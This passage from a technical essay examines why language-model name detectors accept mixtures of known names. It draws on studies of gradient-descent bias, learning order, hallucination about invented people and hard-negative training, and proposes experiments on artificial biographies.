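*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent tends towards the widest margin when a flat boundary can separate the examples and the loss has an exponential tail, as the common logistic loss does. Larger weights then always reduce the loss a little more, so the weights grow without limit. Each example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially with its pre-activation. An example with a pre-activation of 5 has about 148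 times the influence of one at 10, so the examples nearest the boundary determine its final direction.

This process is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap to the widest margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the gap halves. Training may therefore stop well before the boundary reaches its final position.

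The result also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, the basis of most language-model training, favors different boundaries. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favors a small sum of absolute weights. For the examples in the top row of the table, it therefore doesn't favor weights of 1 and 1 over weights of 2 and 0, which have the same sum but ignore the surname. Training the bias also slightly changes which boundary counts as widest, though not for the three sets of examples in the table.

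There is some evidence for a similar tendency in deeper networks. The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the theorem to a class of deep networks. In their experiments on image classifiers, margins kept growing after the training error had reached zero. These results don't predict the exact threshold of a neuron in a language model. Whatever the training method, examples that contain all the cues or none of them don't determine how a unit should respond to only some of them.

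### How much a false alarm costs

In real text, no boundary separates the cases perfectly, and a neuron usually contributes to more than one prediction. Whether training produces a stricter detector therefore depends on how much that change would reduce the loss compared with other possible changes.

A language model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A mistake that raises the loss by 2 nats divides the correct token's probability by about 7.4.

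Suppose a neuron fires by mistake on one token in ten million, and each mistake adds 2 nats to the loss. Preventing these mistakes would reduce the average loss by 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token. Suppose the same neuron also responds to an unrelated pattern, which lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on one token in ten thousand. This reduces the average loss by 10⁻⁶ nats per token, five times as much. If the neuron can't both respond to the unrelated pattern and avoid the mistakes, training will favour the unrelated pattern and leave the mistakes in place.

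The mistake is rare, but it would still happen 100,000 times in a trillion tokens. If the network had a spare neuron, it could use that neuron for the unrelated pattern and make the original one stricter. Without a spare neuron, training would make the original stricter only if the mistake became more common or more harmful. If it happened on one token in a million, preventing it would matter twice as much as the neuron's other job.

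Frequency and cost can substitute for each other. If a false alarm is c times as costly as a miss, the best threshold for the noisy two-cue unit described earlier becomes

threshold = 1.5 + σ² ln(rc)

The threshold is 1.32 when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2, there is one partial match per 100 true conjunctions (r = 0.01), and false alarms and misses count equally. It rises to 1.5 if partial matches become 100 times as common, or if each false alarm counts 100 times as much.

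During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, falsely recognizing a stranger often adds little to the loss, because the model has to guess a continuation anyway. Suppose 20% of the strangers in sentences about sport play basketball. If false recognition raises the model's probability for "basketball" from 20% to 50%, and the probabilities of the other sports shrink in proportion, the average loss at that token rises by only 0.19 nats. Even if the probability rises to 90%, the increase is only 1.4 nats. The loss increases only where the text mentions the person's sport.

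False alarms do more harm after fine-tuning, because chat models seem to reuse the same recognition signal to decide whether to refuse. A false alarm can then produce a made-up answer instead of a slightly worse guess. However, the detector developed before fine-tuning, when the mistake did little harm, and it will become stricter only if the fine-tuning examples include partial matches.

### Separate cues before combinations

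Networks also tend to learn what each cue predicts by itself before they learn what combinations predict, so an additive detector may appear first even if the data eventually favour a conjunction.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia language models at many points during training. They generated artificial text that matched the training data only in how often each token occurs, or only in how often each token follows another. The models became good at predicting the single-token text first, and then the token-pair text. Their loss on each kind of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to rely on longer patterns.

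Token-pair frequencies are enough to predict what usually follows "Jordan", but predicting what follows "Michael Jordan" requires the frequencies of sequences of at least three tokens, including the predicted one. The early stage in Pythia therefore corresponds to using one cue at a time.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied larger combinations. They made copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles, each keeping only the interactions among up to a certain number of tokens. They then trained a transformer on the real articles and tested it on the copies. For about 20 passes through the data, it performed similarly on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the copies limited to interactions among a few tokens, but was still improving on the copy that included interactions among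 more tokens.

A more controlled experiment trained a simplified three-layer transformer on artificial data in which tokens interacted in groups of four. Its performance first plateaued at the best level possible for a model limited to pairs, which scores each possible answer by adding one contribution from each token in the context. The network was therefore adding up evidence at this stage, and a response specific to two context tokens came only later. It reached another plateau for groups of three before finally learning the groups of four.

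#### Why some combinations are harder to find

How quickly a network finds a combination depends on whether its parts are useful separately. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied two-layer networks whose inputs are d random values, each 1 or −1. Only a few of the inputs affect the answer, and the network has to discover which. Two of their examples are

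z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The sum is much easier to learn, although it looks more complicated. The network can first detect the separate effect of z₁, then find z₂ through its product with z₁, and then find z₃ in the same way. The number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to d. With z₁z₂z₃ alone, knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the answer, so the network has to find all three at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that it can't do this with a number of examples proportional to d.

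They call a function a merged staircase if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. This property is necessary for such efficient learning, and it is sufficient except in special cases, some of which involve symmetrical functions.

An AND has the property. If each cue is 1 when present and −1 when absent,

z₁ AND z₂ = ¼(1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂)

The terms z₁ and z₂ give the network a way to find the product. But the problem of accepting Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan while rejecting their mixtures has no such terms. If z₁ is 1 for Michael and −1 for Tim, and z₂ is 1 for Jordan and −1 for Duncan, then the right answer is

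½(1 + z₁z₂)

Neither part of the name is informative without the other, so the network has to find both together.

How much harder this is depends on the number of parts. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), the same researchers conjecture that training time grows roughly as dᵏ, where k is the largest number of new inputs the network must find at once, or as d² if k is less than 2. They prove a version of this for certain functions and networks. By this estimate, finding two parts together takes d², the same as finding them one at a time, but finding three together takes d³.

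Adding up the separate cues already predicts much of an AND's answer, which reduces the pressure on a network to learn their product. The network gains even less from learning the product when hard negatives, the inputs with only one cue, are rarer. If the four combinations of two cues are equally common, the best purely additive prediction explains two thirds of the variance in the answer. If each kind of single-cue input makes up only 5% of the examples, and the rest are evenly split between both cues and neither, it explains 91%.

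#### How general is this order?

*Context Staircase* (2026) supports the general pattern. It finds that when a model starts with small weights, simple statistics of the context shape its token vectors before more complex ones do. But in tasks where the simple statistics contain nothing useful, the model makes little progress until the complex ones take effect.

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and seem to prefer simple patterns only because frequent patterns in natural data are often simple. This explanation and a true preference for simplicity make different predictions when a conjunction is more common than its partial matches. In English text, "Angeles" almost always follows "Los", so if frequency determines the order, a model might learn that pair as early as it learns single words.

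A network that learns separate cues first may not keep an additive rule. By the end of its training, Pythia had formed much of the conjunction for athletes' names. But *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) cites evidence that simple functions learned early can still influence a fully trained model. The paper itself tests whether models learn English grammar as rules about word order or about sentence structure. It finds that the training data determine which kind a model prefers, and that models from different training runs can generalise differently. Two training runs might likewise produce detectors of different strictness if the data contain few hard negatives.

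### False answers about unseen people

The link between learning facts and making up answers is easiest to study with invented people, because researchers then know exactly what the model has seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial biographies. Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. A typical sentence is "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics".

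The researchers drew first and middle names from lists of 900 each and surnames from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million full names. The standard set-up had 64,000 people, so about 70 shared any given first name. Because their attributes were random, the individual parts of a name revealed very little about its owner, and the model had to use the combination.

The model first learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people studied statistics. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to learn facts about individuals.

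This fits the idea that a network makes little progress when no cue is informative on its own. But Zucchet and colleagues give more direct evidence that the plateau occurs because the model needs time to form the attention patterns that retrieve facts. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The attention that gathers the parts of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, so it wasn't the main delay.

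The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. A model that distinguished them from the people it was trained on would give each attribute value a probability equal to its overall frequency, for example by spreading its predictions over all 100 majors. The model's predictions matched these frequencies during the plateau, but soon afterwards it began to make confident false predictions about the new people. This started at about the same time as it began to recall facts about people in the training data.

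On average, the model still gave its top answer a lower probability for unseen people than for people in its training data, and it spread the remaining probability more widely. So it had some information about which names were unfamiliar, but not enough to make it predict answers at their overall frequencies.

Nothing in the training data specifically discouraged these errors. The model was trained on about 2 million biographies, or 32 per person, so late in training almost every name had already appeared many times. The model never had to learn how to handle a name that would stay unfamiliar.

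If the unseen people's names came from the same lists, they were new combinations of familiar parts, and the experiment is closer to a test of mixtures than most studies of made-up names. About a fifth of the unseen people would then share two of their three names with someone in the training data. If partial matches cause the false answers, the model should be more confident about these people than about the other unseen people, and it should often give the facts of the person with the similar name. Zucchet and colleagues don't establish which known people influence the predictions for unseen people.

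### Adding hard negatives

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, used similar biographies to test whether a model can learn to refuse questions about unfamiliar people. They invented 20,000 people and pretrained models on 10,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about 5,000 of those 10,000, and to respond "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in the pretraining data.

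The unknown people were good hard negatives because their names followed the same distribution as those of the known people, so a model couldn't spot an unknown person by an unusual first name or surname. Wang and colleagues then measured refusals on 5,000 other unknown people. Any refusals for this group show that the training carried over to new names.

How well it carried over depended on how much the surnames revealed. The researchers linked each surname to particular attribute values, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person's attribute followed this link with probability ρ and was otherwise random. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Among models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones did no better.

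A high ρ makes partial evidence useful. If ρ is 0.9 and strangers follow the same pattern, guessing from the surname is right about 90% of the time. The refusal examples then penalise a guess that would usually be correct, while the examples of known people reward the same association. The models may therefore have made the errors because they kept relying on such a good predictor, even if they could distinguish known names from unknown ones.

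Detecting the false answers from the models' confidence or internal activations also became less accurate as ρ increased. To explain this, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model in which 99% of the labels agree in one region of the input space and the labels are random in another. A predictor that generalises well becomes confident throughout the first region, even on inputs it has never seen, so its confidence there can't be used to tell whether an input was in the training data. Unseen inputs are easy to detect with a predictor that responds only to inputs extremely close to its training examples, but such a predictor doesn't generalise.

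A strict name detector avoids the worst of this trade-off if it controls only whether to answer, because the rest of the network can still use surnames to guess when appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether such a detector formed, because the researchers measured answers and how detectable errors were, not how individual units responded to partial matches. They also varied the surname correlations rather than the number or type of hard negatives.

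Adding new names late in training may also harm existing knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on facts about new people, its recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Training on refusals may be less harmful because it doesn't require the model to store new facts, but it would still have to change the same neurons.

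#### Larger sources of non-existent names

Enough names for a larger experiment are now easy to generate. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 non-existent ones, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the event "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any combination that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, so a model is unlikely to have encountered the remaining partial matches as hard negatives.

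The study tested existing models and did not train any. Gemma 3-12B treated nonexistent items as real in 73.3% of cases, a Mistral model in 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. On average, the six main models made this mistake in 16.2% of cases when asked whether an item existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Some errors therefore occur when a question presupposes that the item is real, though the model might have rejected the item if asked directly.

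A model may have a low error rate because it is more reluctant to answer, not because its detectors are stricter. Jung and Gonen found that models that refused more often for non-existent items also tended to refuse more often for real ones. Their test also excluded people's names, and the invented names of events, works and places were less specific than real ones.

The mixed animal, plant and medicine names in one part of Bang and colleagues' benchmark, such as the non-existent animal "Penapis lusitanica", could serve the same purpose. The number of possible combinations is almost unlimited, so researchers could train on some and test on others.

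### Conditions to test

Artificial biographies would make it possible to vary one condition at a time and measure how units respond to mixtures.

| Condition | What to vary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent hard negatives | The share of training examples with mixed names | Responses to new mixtures weaken as the share rises |
| Costly false alarms | The penalty for answering a question about a mixture | A larger penalty has a similar effect to more hard negatives |
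| Spare capacity | The number of neurons, with the same data | Larger networks reject more mixtures without forgetting known names |
| Informative combinations | How much the answer depends on the full name rather than its parts | Detectors become stricter as the parts become less useful separately |

The hard negatives would have to include mismatches in every part of the name. If all of them combined a known first name with the wrong surname, the calculation for two cues predicts a detector that relies on the surname and accepts it with the wrong first name. Training one model on each type of mixture and testing it on the other would check this.

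Repeating a few hard negatives, even with a very large penalty, may work less well than the threshold formula suggests, because the network can memorise them as exceptions. Researchers can test for this by keeping some mixtures out of training, since 1,500 known people who share no names give more than 2.2 million mixtures. A harder test would choose some of the known people and keep all their name parts out of the hard negatives used in training. If the model still rejects mixtures of those names, it has learned something more general than a list of exceptions.

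Capacity probably matters most when the network has many names to distinguish. Zucchet and colleagues expect storing more people with the same number of neurons to bring the representations of their names closer together, making it harder to tell strangers from people the network has stored. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a larger network won't help much if the surname alone usually gives the right answer.

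Each test should also include known names, some of them misspelled. A stricter detector should reject the mixtures but still recognise the known names. If the model refuses more often for mixtures and known names alike, it has become more cautious.
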